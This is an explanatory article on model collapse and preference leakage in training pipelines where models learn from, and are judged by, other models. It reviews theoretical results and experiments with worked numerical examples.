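# Degenerative feedback loops and preference leakage in model-generated training data

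## How models come to learn from, and be graded by, other models

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and developers build one by training it on very large amounts of existing writing. People wrote nearly all the training text for the first such models and judged the results. Developers now train many models partly on synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote in whole or in part, and they often use another model to judge the answers. Researchers have described two ways this can go wrong. Repeated training on model output can make a model's own output less varied or less accurate, which is called model collapse. A model that grades others can also favour those trained on the output of a model related to the grader, which is called preference leakage.

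### A probability distribution over text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the probability of a text x as a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Each factor is the probability of the next token given everything before it. To produce text, the program samples: it draws a next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Users can adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, written τ, which raises each one to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose two continuations have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The less likely one turns up once in ten draws at a temperature of 1, and about once in eighty at 0.5. A temperature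 above 1 makes unlikely continuations more common. Other settings cut off the least likely tokens altogether. Cut-offs and temperatures below 1 make the text more predictable, but they reduce or remove the tail, which is the rare cases in a distribution, such as an uncommon dialect, a little-known disease, or an odd but valid way to prove a theorem.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text unseen in training, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave each of those tokens a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens. Many papers report the average itself, called cross-entropy or test loss. Because perplexity is based on an average, it can barely change when a model loses a good part of its tail. For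 that reason, *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) separates population risk, the expected error over all real data, from tail risk, the expected error on rare data alone.

Training usually begins with pretraining, a long stage of next-token prediction on text from the web. Supervised fine-tuning then continues training on pairs of prompts and answers. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course on the stages after pretraining that usually only the answer's tokens count towards the error, so the model learns how to respond to prompts rather than how to write them.

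Preference optimisation works from comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In Lambert's example, one answer explains the blue sky by Rayleigh scattering and the other trails off into "it's basically just physics". Many such pairs can train a reward model, which gives any answer a single number r. In the standard form, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

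P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning and a lead of two points 88%. The number then serves as a reward signal, the quantity that further training pushes upwards. A program that checks a sum can also supply a reward signal, and so can a language model acting as judge. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train on the pairs without a separate reward model.

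### Two routes back into training

Some model output returns to training through the web. People publish it, often without a label, and the next crawl collects it. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found images from several earlier generations of image models in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a February 2024 statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the company's models were producing about 100 billion words a day, and put this at a thousandth of what humanity produces. How much of this text ends up on public pages is harder to measure. On this route nobody picks the generator, the model that writes the synthetic data. The crawl brings in the output of many models of different ages, mixed with human text.

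Developers also use models deliberately to prepare training data. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert lists the jobs models now do: writing new prompts from a few examples, answering them, comparing answers, filtering out poor ones, and checking results. Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens.

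Cost explains much of the shift from human to model grading. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs between one and ten dollars or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. He also repeats a rule of thumb that human judgements have high noise and low bias, while model judgements have low noise and high bias. Noise averages out over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent bias does not, and it passes into any model trained on them.

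### A small pipeline, step by step

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a small experiment that had most of the parts of a pipeline in which models learn from and are graded by other models. They had a generator answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and fine-tuned a student, a smaller model that learns from the generator's output, on the answers. They trained other students on other generators' answers to the same prompts. A judge, a language model that scores or compares answers, then read two students' answers to the same question and picked the better one. Developers who practise rejection sampling go one step further than this experiment and put the winning answers into the next training set, which turns the pipeline into a loop. One cycle of training, sampling and building a new training set is called a round.

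Variety can disappear at several points. If the generator would take a certain unusual approach once in 100,000 replies, there is about a 74% chance that none of the 30,000 answers takes it. The student then has no example of that approach to learn from, however faithfully it learns. Sampling at a low temperature makes the approach rarer still. Training adds its own errors, and Xie and Hu list three sources that build up over rounds: a finite sample, a model that cannot represent the true distribution exactly, and a training procedure that does not find the best fit. Finally, the judge's choice removes half of the answers in every comparison. Some of that loss is useful because the rejected half should contain more of the mistakes, but an unusual correct answer can be rejected too.

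The judge's bias, meaning any consistent preference unrelated to quality, enters the training data most visibly when the judge compares answers. Suppose two students give equally good answers, but the judge picks the first student's 60% of the time, perhaps because it favours a certain layout. The next training set then contains three answers in the first student's style for every two in the second's, and the next student learns from that mixture. If the judge and the first generator are the same model, the bias also enters earlier. The generator wrote its 30,000 answers in the style that the judge rewards, and the student picked up that style in fine-tuning, before any comparison took place.

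### Collapse, leakage and their neighbours

Model collapse, in the broad sense, is a loss of variety or accuracy over rounds of training on model output. Xie and Hu distinguish it from some related problems. In catastrophic forgetting, training on new tasks overwrites a model's old skills. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples, whereas collapse needs no attacker. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of the model that taught it, such as a liking for owls, from data that seem unrelated to the trait. Unlike collapse, this can happen in a single round, and the trait may be harmless.

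Preference leakage is an error in measurement. Li and colleagues define it as occurring when a judge related to the student's generator gives the student's answers a higher expected score than an unrelated judge that is equally able to assess quality. They count three kinds of relatedness: the generator and judge may be the same model, one may descend from the other through fine-tuning or training on its output, or both may belong to one family, like two versions of GPT, with a similar design and overlapping training data. Because nobody can be sure of finding an unrelated judge of exactly equal ability, experimenters rely on substitutes such as the preference leakage score, which compares how far two judges each favour their own student.

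Leakage resembles self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text, except that in leakage a different model wrote the text. Li and colleagues used Mistral and Qwen models as students, and the judges, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, came from other companies. Banning models from judging their own answers would prevent self-preference but would not reduce leakage.

Leakage also differs from the better-known problem of test questions appearing in training data. A student model that has seen the questions before does answer them better, though it may be no better at anything else. With leakage, its score can rise even when the questions are entirely new and its answers are no better than a rival's. New questions therefore prevent memorisation from inflating scores, but they don't prevent leakage. Grading against a fixed answer key removes leakage because the judge's preferences can't affect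 the score, but it doesn't help with memorised questions.

In a closed loop, the two failures could make each other worse. A judge that rewards one style narrows the next training set to favour that style, and a student trained on that set may score higher with the same judge, so people could mistake the loss of variety for progress.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Accounts of how serious model collapse is differ widely. Xie and Hu describe it as generally irreversible. Lambert calls it "an outdated worry" that mostly applies to loops in which one model trains on its own unfiltered output. The accounts differ partly because the term is defined in different ways. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions. Many of the papers stated none explicitly, and some relied on more than one.

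The table below groups the eight into the three families they propose, which concern error on real data, the shape of the distribution the model has learned, and the benefit of adding more data. Their text lists a changed scaling law, meaning a changed relation between the amount of data and the error, under both the second and third families, but their diagram puts it only in the third. The last two columns give their verdicts on a toy case in which one fits a linear model to noisy data, generates new noisy data from the fit, and fits again. In a replace loop, each round's synthetic data replace all earlier data, while in an accumulate loop they are added to the earlier data, including the original real data.

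| Family | What counts as collapse | Accumulate loop | Replace loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on real data | Error rises rapidly and critically | No | Yes |
| Error on real data | Error rises at all, compared with training on real data | Yes | Yes |
| Error on real data | Error grows without bound over rounds | No | Yes |
| Shape of the distribution | Variance shrinks towards zero | No | No |
| Shape of the distribution | Whole clusters of real data vanish or blur together | No | No |
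| Shape of the distribution | The tail of the real data vanishes | No | No |
| Shape of the distribution | Outputs appear that the real distribution does not contain | No | No |
| Value of more data | Error falls with added data along a different curve than before | Yes | Yes |

The same accumulate loop counts as model collapse under two definitions but not under six others, so saying that a method "avoids collapse" means little without the definition. Lambert's verdict, for instance, relies partly on work that measures average error, which is a poor guide to the tail. Schaeffer and colleagues think the popular alarm is overblown, but they still expect real tail data to be lost, and say that nobody knows how much or how fast.

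A single paper can also use more than one definition of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a prominent paper by Shumailov and colleagues, *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), which defines early collapse as loss of the tail and late collapse as the merging of clusters. In its experiment with a small language model, perplexity rose at first, then fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above its starting level. The paper still reported collapse because later models wrote things the original would never have written, which is a third definition.

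### One experiment, two verdicts

Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces. After each round they sampled 70,000 new faces from the latest model and added them to a growing pool. They trained each new model from scratch on the whole pool and all the original photographs, making this an accumulate loop. By the fifth round the training set held 280,000 synthetic faces, 80% of the total. They measured error with the Fréchet inception distance, which passes real and generated images through an image-recognition network and computes the distance between the two sets of features. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. It rose faster in a companion run that used no photographs after the first round.

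Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed stock of real data "only delays the inevitable degradation" of the models. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, reprinted the curve and concluded instead that accumulating data avoids collapse rather than merely delaying it. Nobody disputed the numbers. In their mathematical work, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" only for error that grows to infinity, which excludes a curve that flattens. In a separate paper, Schaeffer and colleagues say that Alemohammad's team had implicitly counted any increase in error as collapse, though they are not independent judges, since two of them also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

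That explanation is largely right, but it slightly understates the weaknesses in both sides' claims. Alemohammad and colleagues defined Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD) as a condition in which the expected distance from the real data grows with the number of rounds. A curve that doubles and then flattens meets this definition only until it flattens, so it doesn't justify the word "inevitable". But the published curve covers only about half a dozen rounds, and a plateau that begins at the fifth has too few points to show that the error stays bounded.

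A later paper, *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), calls MAD "mitigated" when the error levels off above that of the first model, and "prevented" only when the loop avoids the decline altogether. If the plateau is real, the face experiment is a case of mitigation. A developer choosing between the first and fifth models would still keep the first, because the fifth's error is twice as large. Someone who wants to know whether synthetic images will eventually ruin every later model would care more about the plateau.

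### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof establishes what must happen in any loop that meets its assumptions, but often not how soon. Schaeffer and colleagues examine a simple loop that is certain to end up repeating one outcome forever, and estimate that at the scale of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. A controlled experiment varies one condition at a time, so it can identify a cause, though usually in models much smaller than those in public use. The language models of Gerstgrasser and colleagues had between 9 million and about 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Researchers can also observe the web and released systems directly, but developers seldom disclose their training data. Li and colleagues found few publicly documented pairs of student and generator. Without such records, an observer can see that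 a model scores suspiciously well or writes monotonously but be unable to tell why.

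## What proofs say about loops that reuse every output

The simplest loop that anyone has analysed starts with a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities, and involves no neural network. Each round draws a sample, counts how often each outcome appears, and uses those proportions as the next round's probabilities. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), the journal version of *The Curse of Recursion*, uses this loop to isolate one cause of collapse. The model copies its data perfectly, so the only error comes from drawing a finite sample.

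### Outcomes that fail to appear

An outcome with a probability of 0.001 appears once on average in a sample of 1,000, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the model trained on that sample gives it a probability of zero. No later round can bring it back, because every later sample comes from a model that never produces it.

An outcome that survives the first round can still disappear later. If it appeared once, its risk in the next round is again 37%. If it appeared three times by chance, its new probability is 0.003 and the risk is about 5%. Across all possible counts, the chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten.

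An outcome that starts with probability 0.001 has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing. Sampling doesn't change an outcome's expected share, so the average across runs stays at 0.001 however many rounds pass. But the loop stops changing only when one outcome fills the whole sample, so each outcome's share ends at either 0 or 1. For the average to remain 0.001, the share must end at 1 in an average of one run out of a thousand and at 0 in the rest. In general, as Shumailov and colleagues show, an outcome with initial probability q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q.

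The same process appears in population genetics as the Wright–Fisher model, which describes how gene variants drift to extinction in a population of fixed size. Schaeffer and colleagues use an estimate from that field for how many rounds the loop lasts before only one outcome remains. The expected number of rounds is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the starting distribution. Entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all outcomes and measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. With two outcomes, the expected number of rounds is about twice this product. Two equally likely outcomes and 1,000 samples give about 1,390 rounds. If one outcome has probability 0.001 and all others are grouped as the second, the same sample size gives only about 16 rounds.

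The formula overstates the survival time when there are many outcomes. The entropy of N equally likely outcomes is ln N, which grows without limit as N does, but the survival time does not. Each item is a copy of one from the round before, so its ancestry can be traced back through the rounds. These lines of descent merge, and on average they reach a single ancestor after about twice as many rounds as there are items per round. All the items are then identical, however many outcomes there were at the start. A loop with 1,000 items per round therefore lasts at most about 2,000 rounds on average.

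This correction hardly affects Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion about public text, since with a quadrillion tokens total collapse would still take about two quadrillion rounds. However, the time to total collapse is a poor guide to how soon rare outcomes disappear. With 1,000 samples, the chance that two randomly chosen items differ falls by 0.1% a round and takes about 690 rounds to halve, yet an outcome expected once per sample has probably disappeared after two rounds. In a larger sample, an outcome must be rarer to be at risk, but one expected to appear once in a round still has a 37% chance of being lost in that round.

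### A bell curve that narrows and wanders

Shumailov and colleagues also analysed a loop for continuous quantities, which fits a Gaussian, or bell curve. Each round estimates the mean and variance of a sample, then draws a new sample of the same size from the Gaussian with that mean and variance. The original data must vary but need not be Gaussian. They proved that, as the loop repeats, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 and the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the fitted Gaussian and the original distribution goes to infinity. This distance reflects how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

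The first part seems to conflict with how the loop estimates variance. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals, on average, the variance of the distribution that produced the sample. So the expected variance stays the same from one round to the next, even as the actual variance shrinks to zero.

The expected variance can stay constant even though the variance in nearly every run shrinks towards zero. As a simplified example, suppose each round multiplies the variance by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the expected variance doesn't change. But one fall and one rise together leave 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the variance, and a long run has about as many falls as rises, so its variance almost always shrinks. The average stays constant because a few runs have many more rises and their variance grows very large. In the Gaussian loop, the factors are closer to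 1, and with 100 samples a typical run loses about 1% of its variance per round.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) simulated a version in which the mean is known and only the variance is estimated. They used 100 samples per round, a starting variance of 1 and 10,000 separate runs. The variance had fallen below 0.05 in about 10% of runs after 100 rounds, and in over 70% after 500. Yet the largest variance in any run at 500 rounds exceeded 10,000. Rare runs like this make the expected squared error of the variance grow without limit, by a factor of about 1 + 2/n per round for a sample of size n. Xu and colleagues argue that developers should care more about the probable result than the average, because a developer trains only one sequence of models.

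Readers could easily assume that the distance in the theorem's second part grows because the tails vanish. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it does not. In one dimension, the squared distance is

(μₜ − μ)² + (σₜ − σ)²,

where μ and σ are the true mean and standard deviation and μₜ and σₜ are the fitted ones after t rounds. If the fitted standard deviation shrinks to zero, the second term settles at σ², which is finite. The first term is the one that diverges. Each round's sample mean misses the current mean by a random amount whose expected square is σ²/n. The misses are as likely to go one way as the other and nothing pulls the mean back, so their squares add up to tσ²/n after t rounds. With 100 samples and 500 rounds, that is five times the original variance.

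The infinite expected distance between the mean and the truth also comes from rare runs, in which the variance grows very large and the mean takes huge steps. The size of each step depends on the current variance, so the mean stops moving as the variance collapses. In one dimension, the mean ends up within one original standard deviation of the truth more often than not. A single run of the loop would almost certainly produce a model that repeats one moderately wrong value.

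The estimates can stop wandering if the sample grows fast enough from round to round. Xu and colleagues consider a Gaussian whose variance is known to be 1, so only the mean is estimated. The expected squared error after many rounds is then the sum of 1 divided by the sample size in each round. If the sample starts at n and doubles every round, this sum is at most 2/n, but after twenty doublings the sample is about a million times its original size. Growth in proportion to the round number is slightly too slow, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, but growth in proportion to any power of the round number above 1 is enough. If the estimates also err consistently in one direction, the errors no longer partly cancel. In one example with such a bias, the sample has to grow faster than the square of the round number.

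### Three ways to feed a regression

Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked what changes if people keep the older data. They used linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs, plus random noise of variance σ². The first model learns its weights from T real examples. Each later round keeps the same inputs, replaces the real answers with the latest model's predictions plus fresh noise, and fits again. The test error is the expected squared gap between predicted and true values, leaving out noise that no model could predict. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and T of at least d + 2, the first model's test error is

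E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

How fast the test error grows depends on how much each round's new noise moves the weights. In a replace loop, the new fit equals the old weights plus a new error of the same size as the first. The errors are independent, so their squares add up and the test error after n rounds is n × E₁, where E₁ is the test error after the first round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues credit this result to Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe.

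The training set can instead grow while remaining purely synthetic, with round n using n × T examples, all from the latest model. Round n then adds an expected squared error of E₁/n, because its training set is n times as large as the first. The total after n rounds is E₁ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which grows roughly as the logarithm of n.

In an accumulate loop, the pool in round n consists of n batches with the same inputs, and a fit to the whole pool is the plain average of separate fits to each batch. The first n − 1 batches average out to the previous weights. The new batch alone would give the previous weights plus a new error, so averaging it with the others divides that error by n. Its square shrinks by a factor of n², and the test error is

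E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < E₁ × π²/6.

This is the exact bound in the paper, and it holds for any number of rounds. The table shows a case with σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, where E₁ = 0.1.

| Rounds | Replace loop | Growing, purely synthetic set | Accumulate loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.519 | 0.163 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.979 | 0.164 |

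The last two columns use equally large training sets in every round, so the amount of data alone cannot explain the difference between them. In the accumulate loop, the older batches keep the new model close to the earlier ones, the first of which was trained on real data. The real batch itself soon becomes a tiny part of the pool.

Accumulation prevents runaway error, but without fresh real data the extra examples bring no improvement. After 100 rounds the pool has 11,100 examples, yet the model's error is 63% higher than that of the first model, which trained on 111. If all 11,100 had been real, the error would have been about 0.0009. The proof also assumes that every model trains on the whole pool, but developers often train on only part of the available data. For samples drawn from an accumulating pool, Schaeffer and colleagues had no proof and could cite only experiments in which the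 loss appeared to stabilise.

### Fresh real data that nobody has labelled

People keep writing, so each new web crawl contains some fresh human text mixed with model output. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) analysed this case in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. Their loop starts with a sample from the real distribution, a Gaussian. Each later round adds a new batch to the pool, and each item in the batch comes from either the real distribution or the latest fitted model. They then estimate the mean and covariance from the whole pool, treating all items alike because they do not know which are real.

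Their criterion depends on two numbers. Let rₜ be the real share of the batch that arrives in round t, and let wₜ be that batch's share of the enlarged pool. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when

r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + r₃w₃ + … = ∞.

Each term is the share of the whole pool that is newly arrived real data. The same condition determines whether the mean, the covariance and the fitted distribution as a whole converge.

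The condition comes from tracking the error in the pool's mean. On average, the synthetic part of each new batch repeats the current error, while the real part has no such error. Adding the batch therefore multiplies the error by 1 − rₜwₜ. After many rounds, the fraction of the original error that remains is the product of these factors, which shrinks to zero exactly when the sum of the terms rₜwₜ is infinite. Each batch also adds sampling error, which later real data reduces in the same way.

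If every batch has the same size, each new batch's weight in the pool falls roughly as 1/t. A fixed real share of 10% then gives the series 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), whose sum is infinite, so the estimates converge. If the real share also falls as 1/t, each term is about 1/t² and the sum is finite. Adding up the real shares alone would give the wrong answer here, because they sum to infinity. A real share that falls as 1/log t gives terms of 1/(t log t), whose sum is infinite but grows only as log log t. The estimates therefore converge even though the real share of new data approaches zero.

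The failure at 1/t happens even though the total number of real items grows without limit. Anyone who could pick out those items and discard the rest would recover the truth. Turgeman and Tirer also show that a share falling as 1/√t fails, although it supplies real items much faster. A real share falling as 1/t would be enough if each new batch were as large as the whole existing pool, because the batch's weight would then stay at one half.

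Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. When batches have equal size and a fixed real share r, the square of an early error shrinks as t^(−2r), where t is the number of batches. The squared sampling error of a purely real dataset shrinks as 1/t. If more than half of each batch is real, early errors fade faster than sampling error, so the loop converges at the usual rate, though its error stays somewhat larger than with purely real data. If more than half is synthetic, early errors fade more slowly than sampling error and eventually make up most of the total error.

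When 90% of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error of the mean takes 32 times as much data. At 99%, it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. The error can also rise before it falls. In a case with 20 original items and batches of 10, it first rose by 25% when batches were 90% synthetic and by 62% when they were 99% synthetic. Turgeman and Tirer calculate how much a perfect detector of synthetic items would help in the same case. Once the pool holds a million items, and 90% to 95% of each batch is synthetic, discarding the synthetic items is equivalent to having about a thousand times as much usable data. When synthetic items are in the minority, the benefit stays limited however large the pool becomes.

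### A small share from a source that never improves

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a result that looks like the opposite. They also studied linear regression, but with a single training set of n examples, and asked what happens as n grows. A share p of the examples comes from a synthetic source with slightly wrong weights, and c² measures the expected squared difference between its answers and the true ones. When n is much larger than the number of inputs, the test error is approximately

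σ²d/n + p²c².

More data shrinks the first part but not the second. The fitted weights settle a fraction p of the way from the true weights to the wrong ones, and squaring that displacement gives p²c². The error stops falling at this level unless the synthetic share goes to zero.

The paper's main example is a synthetic share of 1%. If c² and σ² are both 1, the error levels off at a floor of 0.0001, and the first part of the formula falls to that size only when there are 10,000 examples per input. The synthetic examples do little harm until then, and adding data barely helps once the count is well above 10,000. At a 10% share the floor is 0.01, and 100 examples per input are enough to reach it. A 1% share is therefore enough to stop improvement, but the floor can be very low when the share is small. Giving the synthetic examples less weight does not remove the floor. As the training set grows,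 the best weight for them approaches zero, which is equivalent to discarding them.

Dohmatob and colleagues also looked for the effect in small language models. They used BabiStories, a collection of simple stories written by a larger model, as the real data. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on these stories, had it write synthetic versions, and trained new models on mixtures of the two. With synthetic stories in the mix, models improved more slowly as the amount of training text grew. The researchers expected the improvement to level off eventually, but the experiment did not clearly show this.

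Larger models did not reliably help. In a simplified theory of neural networks, larger models generally suffer more when the synthetic data are poor, although this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples. Among GPT-2 models trained only on synthetic stories, the deeper ones did better below about 10 billion tokens and worse above about 30 billion.

A generator can also have a fixed flaw because it leaves out part of the tail. Suppose 2% of real questions concern subjects that a generator never writes about. A student that learns only from that generator will do badly on those questions, however many examples it trains on. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, describe several such changes in scaling laws. Added data can stop improving the model, the curve can shift with each round, and a model can lose skills. When they mixed human and synthetic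 data, they also found grokking, in which a long period of little progress ends in a sudden gain. They tested the theory on a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learning arithmetic, and on Llama 2 generating text.

### Why the results do not contradict each other

The floor in *Strong Model Collapse* depends on a source that never improves. The paper also analyses the case where people retrain the source every round on the latest mixture of real and synthetic data. Each round then changes the source's squared error from c² to p²c² + σ²d/n, where p is the synthetic share of the mixture. With a half-synthetic mixture, each round removes three quarters of the error carried over from the previous one. The test error eventually settles at σ²d/n divided by 1 − p², which is 1.33 times σ²d/n for a half-synthetic mixture and 5.3 times for a 90% synthetic one. Both errors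 fall towards zero as n grows, so adding data helps again.

If the mixture contains almost no real data, the old error no longer fades and each round adds another σ²d/n, so the error grows linearly, as in the replace loop. The same formula therefore describes both recovery and continued growth in error, depending on the share of real data.

Turgeman and Tirer's loop recovers for a similar reason. The model that generates the synthetic items also learns from fresh real items, so its mistakes shrink over time. Old batches from worse models stay in the pool but make up a shrinking share of it. A web on which people publish the output of regularly retrained models is closer to this case, while a developer who keeps adding answers from one frozen model to every training set is closer to the fixed source in *Strong Model Collapse*.

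Both recovery results assume that the model could represent the truth given enough data. A Gaussian can fit Gaussian data, and a linear model can fit a linear rule. A neural network with a persistent blind spot would put the same flaw into each new batch even after retraining, so it would behave partly like a fixed source.

The rest of the disagreement comes from the definition of collapse. The table applies three definitions to the loops above. A "yes" means collapse occurs. More data means more rounds in the first four rows and a larger training set in the last two.

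| Loop | Error grows without limit | Error never approaches zero | More data helps less than real data would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace loop, no fresh real data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accumulate loop, no fresh real data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accumulate loop, 10% of each batch real | No | No | Yes |
| Accumulate loop, 75% of each batch real | No | No | No |
| One training set, 1% from a fixed, flawed source | No | Yes | Yes |
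| Flawed source retrained each round, fixed real share | No | No | No |

In the last column, "no" means the error falls at the same rate as with real data, though from a higher level. In the third row, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, which removes most of the value of collecting more. Turgeman and Tirer count this loop as having avoided collapse, and it does eventually converge to the truth.

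### Tests on a diffusion model

Turgeman and Tirer also tried their loop on a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They trained the model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In each round they pooled real and generated images without labeling which were which, and measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance.

Most of the results followed the theory. Later models were better than the first in every run that received some fresh real images. No later model beat the first in the run without them, but the error stayed bounded. Improvement was slower when the share of real images was lower. When each batch was 25% synthetic, the curve ran roughly parallel to the one for purely real batches, at a slightly worse level. Discarding the generated images would have helped far more at 75% synthetic than at 25%.

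The one result that contradicted the theory was that quality stopped improving after some number of rounds at high synthetic fractions, whereas the proof predicts slow but endless progress. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple training method and small model may be responsible. This is plausible and fits the worry about blind spots, because a small model that cannot capture the photographs exactly will keep returning the same errors to the pool. The experiment cannot show whether the plateau is permanent or the training method needs adjusting.

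### Models that learn from one another

The loops so far have each contained one line of models. In practice, companies train on the output of their competitors' models as well as their own. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first's output. Each round, every model with an incoming arrow trains on fresh data from its sources. A source is stable if it does not change between rounds, as with a supply of real data or a model that nobody retrains.

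Wu and colleagues define collapse as an error that grows without limit relative to the error from training on the same amount of real data. A model collapses if no stable source reaches it, either directly or through other models. Every model that learns from such a model, directly or indirectly, also collapses. All other models avoid collapse, provided that none of them would be far worse than the rest when trained on real data. Wu and colleagues prove this for linear regression and extend it to a broad class of statistical estimates when samples are very large.

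In one example, three models learn only from one another, while a fourth learns from real data and from one of those three. The three collapse because nothing corrects their errors. The fourth collapses too, even if nearly all its training data are real, because those real data never reach the other three. In a single line of models, a steady share of real data is usually enough to prevent collapse.

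In a second example, one frozen model supplies training data to several others, and none of them collapses. Wu and colleagues then add one connection, so that the frozen model starts learning from a model that learns only from it. These two models now learn only from each other. As a result, all five models in the network collapse, including one that still receives fresh real data.

The theorem gives no timescale, but one can be estimated from the regression numbers in the earlier table. Suppose a student model takes 1% of each training set from a model in a replace loop and the rest from real data. The looped model's error grows by 0.1 each round, and the student inherits one ten-thousandth of that error, the square of 1%. The inherited error would take 10,000 rounds to reach 0.1, the error of the first model. With monthly retraining, that would be more than 800 years. At a 50% share, it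 would take four rounds.

A frozen model counts as a safe source here, while *Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob and colleagues, shows a fixed source doing permanent harm, because the two papers use different baselines. In their regression theorem, Wu and colleagues do not let batches grow as fast as the number of rounds. A model trained on a bounded amount of real data therefore still has some error, and a fixed flaw in the source makes the student worse by only a limited factor. Dohmatob and colleagues let the training set grow until a model trained on real data would have almost no error, so even a small fixed flaw makes up nearly all of the error that remains.

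## What proofs say about loops that select outputs

Developers seldom reuse every output. They keep answers that pass a test or that a judge or user prefers. Without this selection, an outcome's expected share stays the same from round to round, and its actual share changes only by chance. Selection shifts the expected share in one direction, and using a larger sample doesn't reduce this shift.

### How selection compounds

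The image service Midjourney shows users four images for each prompt and lets them enlarge a favourite. Only enlarged images went into JourneyDB, a public dataset for training image models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, turned this kind of choice into a mathematical model. A generator draws K outputs, and a selector picks one of them with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the output's reward. With two outputs this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next generator then learns the distribution of the winners exactly, so that

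pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · Hₜ(x).

The factor Hₜ(x) is K times the average probability that x wins against K − 1 other outputs from the same generator. An output that wins 1/K of its contests has a factor of 1, so its probability stays the same. An output that wins more often becomes more common each round, by at most a factor of K.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. This average therefore rises fastest while outputs differ most in reward, and it stops rising only when all remaining outputs have the same reward. In the limit, the expected reward reaches the highest level the first generator could produce, even if nobody trains on the reward directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback raises a model's reward while penalising it for moving away from its starting point. If K is very large, t rounds of selection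 give the same distribution as this method with a penalty of strength 1/t.

The loop loses variety in the process, because every output below the top reward eventually disappears. Outputs that tie for the top reward keep their original proportions to one another, so the loss depends on how many tie. A pass-or-fail test of mathematical proofs gives every correct proof the same reward, so an unusual but valid proof survives alongside the usual one. A judge that gives finely graded scores may leave only one answer. The proof that tied outputs keep their proportions assumes unlimited samples. With finite samples, some tied outputs are still lost at random, as in an unfiltered loop.

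### A small bias over many rounds

Suppose that 10% of a generator's answers have a stylistic habit, such as opening with a compliment, that makes them neither better nor worse. The generator writes two answers to each prompt and a judge picks one. When only one of the two has the habit, the judge picks it 60% of the time. If p is the habit's current share, both answers have it with probability p², and exactly one does with probability 2p(1 − p). The share among the winners is then

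p′ = p² + 0.6 · 2p(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.2p².

The bias hardly matters in a single evaluation. Only 18% of the pairs contain one answer with the habit and one without, so the bias changes fewer than two choices in a hundred. If the judge compares two models that each have the habit in 10% of their answers, the bias favours neither.

The effect compounds once the winners become training data. The habit's share rises to 11.8% after one round, about 22% after five and 43% after ten. It passes half in the twelfth round and reaches 85% in the twentieth. The same judge would score this as slow progress, picking the fifth model's answers over the original's in 51.2% of comparisons and the tenth's in 53.3%, although no answer had improved.

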